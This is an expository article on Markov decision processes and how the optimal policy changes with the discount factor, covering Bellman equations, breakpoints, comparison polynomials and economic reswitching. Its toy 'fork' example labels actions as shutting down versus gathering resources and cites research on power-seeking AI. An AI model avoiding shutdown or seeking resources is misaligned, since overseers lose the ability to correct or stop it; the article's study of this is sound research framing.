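# How the optimal policy of a Markov decision process depends on the discount factor

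## What is a Markov decision process, and what does the discount factor do?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions whose results are partly random. At each step, an agent observes the current situation, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new situation. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it in economics, ecology, healthcare, telecommunications and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most versions give a reward less weight the later it arrives, and a number called the discount factor sets how much less. Changing the discount factor changes the total reward, and a large enough change can also abruptly make a different way of behaving the best one.

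### States, actions, rewards and policies

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. Each pair of a state s and an action a has a reward r(s, a) and a transition probability for each possible next state. Costs are negative rewards. "Markov" means that the current state and action must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, if a machine breaks down more often as it ages, the state must include its age.

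*Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes, gives the example of an unreliable old machine that washes and paints objects. The object is dirty, clean, painted or ejected, and the operator has three buttons: wash, paint and eject. Washing leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object works with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the paint misses, and with probability 0.1 the machine dumps rusty dust on the object and makes it dirty. Ejecting a painted object gives a reward of 10, ejecting an unpainted one gives 0, and each press of wash or paint gives −3. Nothing happens after ejection.

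A policy is a rule that fixes one action for each state, such as "wash if dirty, paint if clean, eject if painted". More complicated rules, which choose actions at random or depend on the whole history, gain nothing in this setting. *Markov Decision Problems*, a chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the intuition. Suppose two histories end in the same state and the agent acts differently after each. The possible futures are then identical, so the agent can use the more valuable continuation after both histories and lose nothing. The chapter then proves that at least one policy of this kind is best from every starting state.

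This matters because there are only finitely many such policies. Their number is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. For the machine, this is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, if we ignore buttons that the operator presses after the object has left.

### The value function and the Bellman equation

To compare policies one needs a score for each. The value function v gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards under a given policy:

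v(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward collected now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. γ = 1 is excluded because the sum can then be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies. For example, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step would both have an infinite total, even though the second is better.

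Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms. After one step the agent faces the same kind of endless problem again, only from a new state. So the value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation. For the machine, under the policy "wash, paint, eject", it reads:

v(dirty) = −3 + γ[0.9 v(clean) + 0.1 v(dirty)]

v(clean) = −3 + γ[0.8 v(painted) + 0.1 v(clean) + 0.1 v(dirty)]

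v(painted) = 10

There is one linear equation for each state, with as many unknowns as equations. Matrix notation packs them into a single line. Let r be the column of rewards under the policy, and let P be the square table whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state. For the machine they are:

| State | Action | Reward r | P: to dirty | to clean | to painted | to ejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
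| Dirty | Wash | −3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Paint | −3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Painted | Eject | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ejected | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Bellman equation then becomes

v = r + γPv

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix, and hence, as Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Iteration*, writes it,

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

The inverse of I − γP exists whenever γ is below 1. Each row of P adds up to 1, so the series I + γP + γ²P² + … converges, and multiplying it by I − γP gives I. Applying the term γᵗPᵗ to r gives the discounted reward that the agent expects t steps from now.

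Solving the machine's equations at γ = 0.9 gives a dirty object a value of about 0.89. Ejecting it unpainted is worth 0, so washing is better. At γ = 0.7, the same policy is worth about −1.40 from the dirty state, so ejecting the object is better. The machine itself has not changed, but the lower γ gives less weight to the later payment of 10.

A policy is optimal at a given γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Several policies can tie, and together they make up the optimal policy set at that γ. They all share one value function, v\*, which satisfies a version of the Bellman equation. As Van Roy (2025) sets out in *Value Functions*, v\*(s) is the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of r(s, a) plus γ times the expected v\* of the next state. Any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. The maximum makes these equations nonlinear, but they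 still have exactly one solution.

### What γ means

The most familiar interpretation of γ is impatience. Puterman and Chan (2022) explain in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that at γ = 0.95, a decision maker is indifferent between one unit of reward next period and 0.95 units now. A unit two periods away is worth 0.95², or about 0.90 units now, and each further period of delay multiplies its value by 0.95 again.

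Strong impatience can make reckless behaviour optimal. In an example from *Markov Decision Problems*, a decision maker can collect 5 at every step forever, or gamble. Gambling yields 10 now and 10 at the next step, followed by a 90% chance of falling permanently into a state with a reward of −100 at every step and a 10% chance of returning to the start. Calculating the values at γ = 0.2 gives about 7.5 for always gambling and 6.25 for always playing safe, so gambling is optimal. At γ = 0.3, gambling is worth only about 1.4 and playing safe about 7.1.

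One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, but the process ends after every step with probability 1 − γ. A reward t steps away then arrives only if the process survives t times, which has probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore the same as the expected discounted total without this risk of ending. Puterman and Chan suggest this reading for a foraging animal that a predator may kill at any time. It requires that the risk not depend on what the agent does. If some actions make an early end more likely, that difference belongs in the transition probabilities, not in γ.

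If the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which gives a rough planning horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The weights 1, γ, γ², … also add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no reward exceeds M, no policy can have a value above M/(1 − γ). Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 the steps after the tenth carry about 35% of the total weight.

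γ is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of a century if each step lasts a year, but less than two minutes if each step lasts a second. Puterman and Chan consider discounting inappropriate for a queue whose manager picks a service rate every second, since a customer served later in the day matters as much as one served now. They would use the long-run average reward per step instead.

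In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out that choosing γ is a recognised difficulty in reinforcement learning. In finance or healthcare, a value close to 1 may reasonably describe people's preferences. In other applications, engineers include γ to help the algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates, rather than to represent a preference. The optimal policy still depends on γ in these cases, so it is useful to know how sensitive the policy is to the exact value.

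### The same quantity as an interest rate

Economists usually express time preference as an interest rate, here written ρ. One unit set aside now grows to 1 + ρ units by the next step, so one unit due at the next step is worth 1/(1 + ρ) today. That present value is what γ measures. Hence

γ = 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ = (1 − γ)/γ

A discount factor γ of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate ρ of 100% per step, 0.95 to about 5.3%, and 0.99 to about 1.0%. A very patient agent has γ near 1 and ρ near 0. Each number determines the other, but some of the algebra is easier in ρ because perfect patience corresponds to ρ = 0.

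### The fork

The machine has random transitions and 27 policies, which is more than one wants for working by hand. A simpler example, the fork, has a single decision and no randomness. The agent begins in a start state with three actions:

- Action A (shut down) pays 6 now and nothing after.
- Action B (keep working) pays 3 now and 3 at every later step.
- Action C (gather resources first) pays 0 now and 4 at every later step.

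Each action leads to its own state, where the agent has no more choices and collects a fixed reward of 0, 3 or 4 per step forever. The fork therefore has four states and three policies, one for each action at the start. The rewards are invented, and the labels matter only when the example is used to model an agent that can accept or avoid shutdown.

The value of A is 6 for any γ, because its entire reward arrives immediately. Under B, the agent receives a reward of 3 at every step, starting now. One step later it faces the same stream of rewards again, so the value v of B satisfies v = 3 + γv, which gives v = 3/(1 − γ).

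For C, the follow-up state gives a reward of 4 at every step, so by the same reasoning its value is 4/(1 − γ). The agent takes one step to get there and receives no reward for it, so the value from the start is γ times that state's value, or 4γ/(1 − γ). The matrix formula gives the same answer. If we include only the start and C's follow-up state, r is the column (0, 4), and I − γP has the rows (1, −γ) and (0, 1 − γ). Its inverse has the rows (1, γ/(1 − γ)) and (0, 1/(1 − γ)), and multiplying it by r gives 4γ/(1 − γ) for the start.

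In terms of the interest rate the three values are 6, 3 + 3/ρ and 4/ρ. Here are the numbers for an impatient, a middling and a fairly patient agent:

| γ | ρ | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | A: 6 | B: 3/(1 − γ) | C: 4γ/(1 − γ) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.4 steps | 6 | 4.29 | 1.71 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.5 steps | 6 | 7.50 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10 steps | 6 | 30.00 | 36.00 | C |

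The rewards and transitions are the same in every row, but the best action changes from A to B to C. In the middle row, where γ = 0.6, actions A and C are worth the same, but B is worth more than both, so the tie doesn't affect the best action.

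## Why does the optimal policy change at only finitely many discount factors?

The best action in the fork changes somewhere between γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, and again somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. In any finite MDP, however large, finitely many breakpoints divide the range 0 ≤ γ < 1 into intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same inside each interval. The optimal policy therefore cannot shift little by little as γ rises, or alternate endlessly between two policies as γ approaches 1.

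The result goes back to two papers from the 1960s. In one of them, *Discrete dynamic programming* (1962), David Blackwell studied the case γ = 1 as a limit of smaller discount factors (Celebratio Mathematica reproduces the abstract). The main result, as Grand-Clément and Petrik state it, is that every finite MDP has at least one policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. This covers only the last interval, but the same reasoning works over the whole range. Feinberg and He call the full theorem well known in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), and cite one of Blackwell's proofs for it.

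Smallwood's *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966) also covers the other intervals. Smallwood studied them because people often don't know the right discount factor precisely. The paper gives a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to map which policy is best at each γ. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg's *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (1985) credits both Blackwell and Smallwood with the division into finitely many intervals.

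### The proof

Fix a policy. Its values solve the linear equations (I − γP)v = r. Cramer's rule, a formula from linear algebra, expresses each unknown in such a system as a ratio of two determinants. If we write A for I − γP, then

v(s) = det(Aₛ) / det(A)

where Aₛ is the matrix we get by putting r in place of A's column for state s. A determinant is a sum of products of matrix entries. Each entry of A is a constant or a linear function of γ, so both determinants are polynomials in γ, and with n states their degree is at most n. The denominator is never 0 for γ below 1, because A has an inverse there.

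For action C in the fork, the two determinants are 4γ and 1 − γ, and their ratio is the value found earlier. For the painting machine under the policy "wash, paint, eject", Cramer's rule gives, after a common factor cancels,

v(dirty) = (7.2γ² − 2.4γ − 3) / (1 − 0.2γ − 0.08γ²)

For any two policies and a given state, the difference between the policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it is 0 only where its numerator is 0. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so the two values are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many.

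In the machine example, ejecting a dirty object is worth 0, so washing it first is equally good when 7.2γ² − 2.4γ − 3 = 0. The roots are 5/6 and −1/2, and only 5/6 is a possible discount factor. This agrees with the earlier results, where washing was worth less than 0 at γ = 0.7 and more than 0 at γ = 0.9.

This step works because a ratio of polynomials can cross 0 only finitely many times. Continuity alone would not be enough. The function (1 − γ) sin(1/(1 − γ)) is continuous for γ < 1, but it crosses 0 infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

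Two value curves for the same state meet without coinciding everywhere at only finitely many γ, because there are finitely many states and pairs of policies, and each pair contributes finitely many such points per state. Between two neighbouring points, the difference between two policies' values in a state cannot change sign, since it would have to pass through 0. A policy that is at least as good as all others at one γ in the gap is therefore at least as good as all others throughout the gap. So the set of optimal policies is constant there, which proves the theorem.

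The list usually contains many points at which the optimal policy set does not change, so its length is a poor estimate of the number of breakpoints. Alexander Turner and colleagues give an explicit upper limit on that number in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), building on a 1968 result of Lippman.

As *Markov Decision Problems* points out, the theorem means that a decision maker needs to know only which interval γ lies in, not its exact value. The proof also shows that the optimal value of a state is the maximum of finitely many ratios of polynomials. *The Value Functions of Markov Decision Processes* (Lehrer, Solan and Solan, 2015) proves conversely that any such maximum is the value function of some MDP, provided that every root of the denominators, including complex roots, either has absolute value above 1 or is a root of unity (a number with some positive power equal to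 1) that occurs only once. The denominators det(I − γP) satisfy this condition once common factors cancel, so it is the only further restriction on how optimal values can vary with γ.

### The fork's breakpoints

The fork has three policies, so there are three pairs to compare at the start. A and B are equally good when 6 = 3/(1 − γ), which gives γ = 1/2. B and C are equally good when 3 = 4γ, which gives γ = 3/4. A and C are equally good when 6(1 − γ) = 4γ, which gives γ = 3/5.

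| Crossing | γ | ρ | Value of the two actions | Value of the third action | Breakpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1 | 6 | C: 4 | Yes |
| A and C | 3/5 | 2/3 | 6 | B: 7.5 | No |
| B and C | 3/4 | 1/3 | 12 | A: 6 | Yes |

A is therefore best below γ = 1/2, B between 1/2 and 3/4, and C above 3/4. The crossing at 3/5 is the tie between A and C already seen at γ = 0.6, where B is better than both. If we plot the three values against γ, the optimal value at each γ is given by the highest curve. These highest points form the upper envelope, and only crossings on the envelope can be breakpoints. If we removed action B from the fork, the crossing at 3/5 would lie on the envelope and become the only breakpoint.

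At both breakpoints, the agent starts giving up reward now for more reward later. Moving from A to B reduces the immediate reward by 3 and adds 3 at every later step. Moving from B to C reduces the immediate reward by another 3 but adds only 1 at every later step, so it requires a higher discount factor. Turner proves a general version for deterministic environments in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Given the states and the possible moves between them, there is a reward function for which the optimal policy changes with γ if and only if rewards can be assigned so that the agent must choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. According to the thesis, the vast majority of deterministic environments meet this condition.

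### What happens at a breakpoint

The optimal value is continuous at a breakpoint, because it is the maximum of finitely many continuous curves, but it usually has a kink there. At γ = 1/2 in the fork, the slope of the optimal value at the start rises from 0 under A to 12 under B. At γ = 3/4 it rises from 48 under B to 64 under C. The slope can only jump upwards, because a curve that overtakes another cannot have the smaller slope at the crossing. If the two slopes are equal there, there is no kink.

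Feinberg and He bound how much the optimal value can change between two discount factors γ₁ < γ₂. No state's optimal value changes by more than (γ₂ − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) times the largest absolute optimal value of any state at γ₁, whether or not there are breakpoints in between. In the fork, the best action changes from B to C between γ = 0.74 and 0.76, but no state's optimal value can change by more than about 1.28. The start's optimal value rises from 11.54 to 12.67, and an agent that kept choosing B at γ = 0.76 would get 12.50. So just past a breakpoint, the old policy is only slightly worse than the new one, even if the two behave very differently.

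The set of optimal policies jumps at a breakpoint, where it is larger than on at least one side. If a policy is optimal at every γ just below the breakpoint, its value equals the optimal value at those γ. Both values are continuous in γ, so they are also equal at the breakpoint, and the policy is optimal there too. The same argument works from above, so the set at the breakpoint contains every policy that is optimal just below or just above it.

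It also contains every state-by-state mixture of these policies, because any policy that picks a maximising action of the Bellman equation in each state is optimal. For example, an MDP could contain two copies of the fork, with the agent beginning at one of the two starts. Choosing B at both starts is optimal just below γ = 3/4, and choosing C at both is optimal just above. At exactly 3/4, it is also optimal to choose B at one start and C at the other, although neither of these mixed policies is optimal at any other γ. If k states each have two tied actions, there are 2ᵏ optimal policies. A result in *Markov Decision Problems* shows that a randomised policy is optimal exactly when its random choice attains the Bellman maximum in every state, so at γ = 3/4 the agent could also choose between B and C by tossing a coin.

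A breakpoint need not bring in a new policy for the next interval. Suppose an agent can do nothing and earn 0 forever, or start a project with rewards of −1 now, 4 at the next step, −4 at the step after and nothing from then on. The project is worth

−1 + 4γ − 4γ² = −(1 − 2γ)²

This is negative at every γ except 1/2, where it is 0. The project is therefore optimal only at γ = 1/2, where it ties with doing nothing. Doing nothing is the only optimal choice at every other γ. The two curves touch at 1/2 without crossing, so the optimal value has no kink there. γ = 1/2 still counts as a breakpoint because two policies are optimal there and only one is optimal on either side.

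Such examples are easy to build, because if an agent receives a fixed sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and ends in a state with no reward, its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. However, they depend on exact rewards. If the first payment were −1.01 instead of −1, the project would never be optimal, and if it were −0.99, the project would be strictly better than doing nothing on a short interval around 1/2.

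A γ at which all states have the same optimal value cannot be a breakpoint, as Feinberg and He also prove. Suppose every state has optimal value c at some γ. Then where the agent goes next makes no difference, so by the Bellman equation, c equals the highest immediate reward in the state plus γc. The highest immediate reward is therefore the same number R = (1 − γ)c in every state. An agent that always takes an action with reward R gets R/(1 − γ) at any other γ too, and no policy can do better. Every other policy takes a lower reward in some state and has a lower value from that state. So the set of optimal policies never changes, and the MDP has no breakpoints.

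### Why it is enough to change one state at a time

The proof compares every pair of policies, and the number of pairs grows very quickly. The machine's 27 policies form 351 pairs. Comparing each pair in each of three states (an ejected object is always worth 0) takes 1,053 comparisons, but one can ignore most of them.

Two policies are adjacent if they differ in exactly one state. Let π be a policy with values v, and suppose the agent takes some action a once, in state s, and then returns to π for good. The gain or loss from doing this is

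c(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected v of the next state) − v(s)

This quantity is called the reduced cost of a in linear programming. Despite the name, a positive reduced cost means a gain, because the agent is maximising rewards. The reduced cost of π's own action is 0, by the Bellman equation.

Reduced costs describe a deviation that happens once, but they also determine the effect of changing the policy permanently. Let π′ be another policy with rewards r′, transition table P′ and values v′, and let c be the column of reduced costs, relative to π, of the actions that π′ chooses. Since (I − γP′)v′ = r′,

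(I − γP′)(v′ − v) = r′ + γP′v − v = c

and hence

v′ − v = (I − γP′)⁻¹c

The inverse equals I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, so all its entries are nonnegative and its diagonal entries are at least 1. The total gain from a starting state is the sum of the one-time gains across states, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under π′.

If adjacent policies π and π′ differ only in state s, then c is 0 everywhere except at s. The value of s changes by the reduced cost times a factor of at least 1, so the change has the same sign as the reduced cost. The value of every other state changes in the same direction or stays the same. Changing the policy in one state therefore never raises the value of one state while lowering the value of another.

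This gives a simple test: a policy is optimal exactly when no adjacent policy improves on it. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves this from first principles. One direction is immediate, since no policy improves on an optimal one. For the other, suppose π is not optimal, so that some policy π′ has a higher value from some state. Then v′ − v in the formula above has a positive entry. Because the inverse has no negative entries, c must also have a positive entry, at some state s. Changing π only in state s, to the action that π′ takes there, gives an adjacent policy. The reduced cost of that action depends only on π and the action, so it is still positive, and the new policy is better than π.

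The result is a little surprising, because two changes can improve the outcome from a given state only when made together. At γ = 0.9, suppose the machine's operator ejects every object. For a dirty object, washing alone loses 3, because the operator then ejects the clean object unpainted. Painting clean objects alone makes no difference to a dirty object, which never becomes clean. The example is consistent with the result because an optimal policy must be best from every state, and painting already has a reduced cost of −3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.2 from the clean state. Once the operator paints clean objects, a clean object is worth about 4.62, and the reduced cost of washing a dirty one becomes −3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.62, or about 0.74. These two one-state improvements lead to the optimal policy.

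### Breakpoints as roots of comparison polynomials

A reduced cost is a ratio of polynomials in γ because each entry of v is. Multiplying it by det(I − γP), the common denominator of π's values, gives a polynomial. The determinant is 1 at γ = 0 and never 0 for 0 ≤ γ < 1, so it is positive throughout that range and the multiplication preserves the sign. The polynomial's sign therefore shows which of the two adjacent policies is better at the state where they differ, which makes it a comparison polynomial for the pair. Cancelling positive common factors does not change the sign either.

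In the fork, the reduced cost of C under policy B is 4γ/(1 − γ) − 3/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 4γ − 3. In terms of the interest rate, the comparison becomes 1 − 3ρ. In the machine example, under the policy that paints clean objects but ejects dirty ones, the comparison polynomial for washing a dirty object is 7.2γ² − 2.4γ − 3, whose only root in [0, 1) is 5/6.

Every breakpoint is a root of a comparison polynomial for some adjacent pair. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this for the last breakpoint, above which every optimal policy stays optimal all the way to 1. Their argument extends to the others. At any breakpoint g, some policy π is optimal at g but not immediately to one side of it, say the right. By the one-state test, at each γ slightly above g some adjacent policy improves on π. There are finitely many adjacent policies, and each comparison polynomial changes sign finitely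 often, so one of these policies improves on π throughout a short interval just above g. Its comparison polynomial is positive on that interval but cannot be positive at g, because π is optimal there, so by continuity it is 0 at g. The argument on the left side is the same.

Not every root of a comparison polynomial is a breakpoint. In the fork, all three policies are adjacent to one another, so 3/5 is a root of a comparison polynomial, but it is not a breakpoint. To find the breakpoints, one still has to check which roots lie on the upper envelope.

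For the machine, this leaves 81 adjacent pairs, each with one polynomial, instead of the 1,053 comparisons. Hordijk and colleagues report that Smallwood's method already examined only policies that differ from the current one in a single action.

### Very impatient agents

At γ = 0 future rewards have no weight, so a policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the highest immediate reward in every state. If that action is unique in each state, the same policy stays optimal for small enough γ > 0, because discounted future rewards are then too small to make up for the immediate reward lost by choosing another action. In the fork, A remains best up to γ = 1/2.

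When actions tie, γ = 0 can itself be a breakpoint. Suppose action A in the fork gave a reward of 3 instead of 6. A and B would then both give 3 immediately, so both would be optimal at γ = 0. But B gives another 3 at the next step and A gives nothing more, so B is strictly better at every γ above 0. The set of optimal policies therefore changes as soon as γ rises above 0.

The general rule follows from writing a policy's values as

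v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

When γ is tiny, each term matters only if the earlier terms are equal. Among actions with the same highest immediate reward, the agent should therefore prefer those with the highest expected reward at the next step, assuming it again takes the best immediate reward there. If these are also equal, it compares expected rewards at the step after that, and so on, as in alphabetical ordering.

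Feinberg and He show that if two policies in an MDP with m states have the same expected reward at each of the first m steps, from every starting state, then they have the same value at every discount factor γ.

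## How many changes can there be, and can an abandoned policy return?

The theorem guarantees that the number of breakpoints is finite, but not that it is small. Every breakpoint is a root of a comparison polynomial for some pair of adjacent policies, so the number of these roots is an upper bound on the number of breakpoints.

### An upper limit

The count depends on the degree of the comparison polynomials. If an MDP has n states, the determinant of (1 + ρ)I − P is a polynomial of degree n in the interest rate ρ, and multiplying a reduced cost by it gives a polynomial of degree at most n. Allamigeon and colleagues show that this polynomial is always 0 at ρ = 0. One can therefore divide it by ρ, which is positive, without changing its sign, and the degree drops to at most n − 1. Unless two adjacent policies tie at every γ, they are therefore equally good at no more than n − 1 discount factors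 between 0 and 1. The number of breakpoints in that range is at most

(number of adjacent pairs) × (n − 1)

A Markov decision process with three states and two actions in each has 2³ = 8 policies. Each policy is adjacent to the three that differ from it in exactly one state, so there are 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 adjacent pairs. Each pair contributes at most 2 roots, which gives at most 24 breakpoints. This count excludes γ = 0, which corresponds to an infinite ρ. Ties between immediate rewards can make γ = 0 a breakpoint too, so the upper bound for 0 ≤ γ < 1 is 25.

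With k actions in each of n states, the same reasoning gives a limit of n(n − 1)(k − 1)kⁿ/2. For two actions per state, the limit is 46,080 with 10 states and about 199 million with 20. It grows exponentially because each additional state multiplies the number of policies by k.

Counting only adjacent pairs of policies lowers the limit considerably. The limit in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* instead counts all pairs of policies that lead to different future visits, separately for each starting state. It allows each pair 2n − 1 crossings, slightly fewer than the 2n + 1 that Lippman proved in 1968. For three states with two actions each, the limit can reach 5 × 28 × 3 = 420. The thesis also conjectures that the true maximum is n − 1 crossings per pair, and the degree bound of Allamigeon and colleagues proves this for adjacent policies.

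Even the smaller limit is usually far too high, since it includes crossings below the upper envelope. For the painting machine, with 81 adjacent pairs and four states, the limit is 81 × 3 = 243, but the machine has only two breakpoints. One is the breakpoint already found at γ = 5/6, and the other is at γ = 3/8, where painting a clean object becomes worthwhile.

The number of states alone does not limit how many times the optimal policy can change. Suppose an agent chooses a whole number i from 0 to k and receives a reward of −i² now. With probability i/k it then receives a reward of k at every later step, and otherwise it receives nothing. Option i is worth −i² + i/ρ, so options i − 1 and i are equally good when 1/ρ = 2i − 1. As γ rises, the best option goes up by one at γ = 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on. This MDP has k breakpoints but needs only three states, however large k is.

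### One decision that changes many times

Having many breakpoints does not require many actions either. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a way to turn any polynomial with integer coefficients and at least one root between 0 and 1 into a deterministic MDP with a single decision. Write the polynomial as

p(γ) = c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + … + c_hγ^h

The MDP has h + 1 states arranged in a circle. The agent has a choice only in the first state, where it can stay and receive 0 or set off around the circle. If it sets off, it receives c₀ on the first move, c₁ on the second, and so on, up to c_h on the last move, which returns it to the first state.

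Staying forever is worth 0. Going around forever is worth p(γ) for the first lap, γ^(h+1)p(γ) for the second, and so on, which adds up to

p(γ) / (1 − γ^(h+1))

The denominator is positive, so going around is better exactly when p(γ) is positive. The decision changes wherever p crosses 0. It always crosses at a simple (unrepeated) root, but at a double root it may touch 0 without crossing it, as it did for the project that paid −1, 4 and −4.

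For example, the polynomial (4γ − 1)(2γ − 1)(4γ − 3) has simple roots at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Multiplying it out gives

−3 + 22γ − 48γ² + 32γ³

On a circle of four states with rewards −3, 22, −48 and 32, the optimal policy is to stay when γ is below 1/4, go around when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, stay again between 1/2 and 3/4, and go around again above 3/4.

The rewards can be chosen to place the roots anywhere, so a single two-way decision in an MDP with n states can change n − 1 times. This is also the upper limit for one pair of adjacent policies, so the limit is exact when there is only one such decision. Integer coefficients restrict how precisely the rewards can be tuned, which affects how close to 1 the last breakpoint can lie but not the number of changes.

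### A policy that returns

These examples also show that an agent can abandon a policy as it becomes more patient and return to it when it becomes even more patient.

The simplest case needs three rewards. Suppose an agent can do nothing and earn 0, or accept a contract that pays 2 now, costs 9 at the next step and pays 9 at the step after. The contract is worth

2 − 9γ + 9γ² = (1 − 3γ)(2 − 3γ)

Both factors are positive below γ = 1/3 and negative above γ = 2/3. Between these roots they have opposite signs, so the contract's value is negative.

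| γ | Payment now | Cost at the next step | Payment at the step after | Total | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.90 | 0.09 | 1.19 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 2 | −4.50 | 2.25 | −0.25 | Reject |
| 0.9 | 2 | −8.10 | 7.29 | 1.19 | Accept |

A very impatient agent accepts because it cares mostly about the immediate 2, and a very patient one accepts because the later cost and payment nearly cancel, leaving a net gain of about 2. At γ = 0.5, the agent declines because the cost is still close enough to matter, while the payment that would offset it has lost three quarters of its value.

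The two agents that accept this contract do so for different reasons, but an observer who sees an agent accept it learns only that γ is at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi face this ambiguity in *What is your discount factor?*, where they try to infer an agent's discount factor from its policy in a known MDP. They note that a policy can be optimal on two separate intervals, so their algorithm returns a union of ranges.

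For the same reason, a policy that is optimal at both a low and a high discount factor may not be optimal at the values in between.

### When a choice can change only once

The contract in the example brings a gain, then a loss, then another gain, so neither action simply trades something now for something later. Descartes' rule of signs, published in 1637, relates the number of such reversals to the number of possible switches.

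For two policies and a starting state, let dₜ be the expected reward at step t under the first policy minus that under the second. The difference between their values is d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + …, which is a polynomial if the sequence is finite. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots of this polynomial, counted with multiplicity, either equals the number of sign changes in its sequence of coefficients (ignoring zeros) or is smaller by an even number.

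The sequence 2, −9, 9 changes sign twice, so the polynomial 2 − 9γ + 9γ² has either two positive roots or none, and it has two. The sequence 2, −1, 2 also changes sign twice, but 2 − γ + 2γ² is positive at every γ. The rule therefore limits the number of switches but doesn't guarantee that they happen, and some of the roots it counts may lie above 1.

If there is only one change of sign, there can be at most one switch. This case has a short proof that also works for infinite sequences. Suppose that dₜ is never positive before step m and never negative from step m on. Dividing the difference in values by γᵐ does not change its sign, and gives

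(d₀/γᵐ + d₁/γᵐ⁻¹ + … + dₘ₋₁/γ) + (dₘ + dₘ₊₁γ + dₘ₊₂γ² + …)

As γ rises, the losses in the first bracket shrink because their denominators grow, and the gains in the second bracket grow. If there is at least one loss and at least one gain, the expression is strictly increasing, so it can cross 0 only once, from negative to positive. An agent patient enough to accept an early loss for a later gain at one γ would also accept it at any higher γ.

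All the choices in the fork have this form. As the discount factor rises, each pair of actions can switch only once, towards the one with the larger later rewards, so an abandoned action never returns. If a single decision has k actions and every pair switches at most once, each action is best on at most one interval, and there are at most k − 1 breakpoints. The fork has three actions and two breakpoints, which is the maximum.

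Running totals give a better test when the rewards go up and down. Let Dₜ = d₀ + d₁ + … + dₜ. Then

d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + … = (1 − γ)(D₀ + D₁γ + D₂γ² + …)

Since 1 − γ is positive, the same argument applies to the running totals. For example, the differences −4, 3, −1, 5 change sign three times, so Descartes' rule allows up to three switches. Their running totals are −4, −1, −2, 3, and then 3 forever. These change sign only once, so there is at most one switch below γ = 1.

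### The same problem in economics

Economists have met returning choices when evaluating investments. The internal rate of return of an investment is the interest rate at which its discounted costs and earnings cancel. The contract above has two such rates, 50% and 200%, so the usual advice to invest whenever the internal rate of return exceeds the market rate makes no sense for it. James Lorie and Leonard Savage gave a well-known example in 1955, in which a larger oil pump costs an extra 1,600 and brings forward an income of 10,000 from the second year to the first. The larger pump therefore changes the cash flows by −1,600, 10,000 and −10,000, and is worth buying only at interest rates between 25% and 400%.

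In the 1960s, economists argued about a similar effect in capital theory, which they called reswitching. In an example that Paul Samuelson used in 1966, one technique needs 7 units of labour two years before the product is ready. Another needs 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. If producers pay interest on their wage costs, the first technique is cheaper at rates below 50% and above 100%, and the second is cheaper in between. Many economists had assumed that a falling interest rate always moves producers towards techniques that use more capital. Reswitching showed that one cannot, in general, rank techniques this way.

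In 2013, John Quah and Bruno Strulovici studied when greater patience pushes decisions in one direction. One of their main cases is the choice of when to stop an activity for good, where a more patient agent stops later under fairly general conditions. To see why in a simple case, suppose the activity lasts at most a fixed number of steps and stopping never gives a negative payoff. Continuing is worth the next reward plus γ times the value of the position that follows, which is at least 0 because the agent can stop there. By induction backwards from the last step, a higher γ never lowers the value of continuing, while the payoff from stopping now stays the same.

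This result does not apply to the contract because the agent cannot leave it halfway. If the agent could collect the 2 and then leave, it would do so at every γ, so there would be no breakpoints. The result can also fail if leaving carries a penalty, because the next position may then have a negative value.

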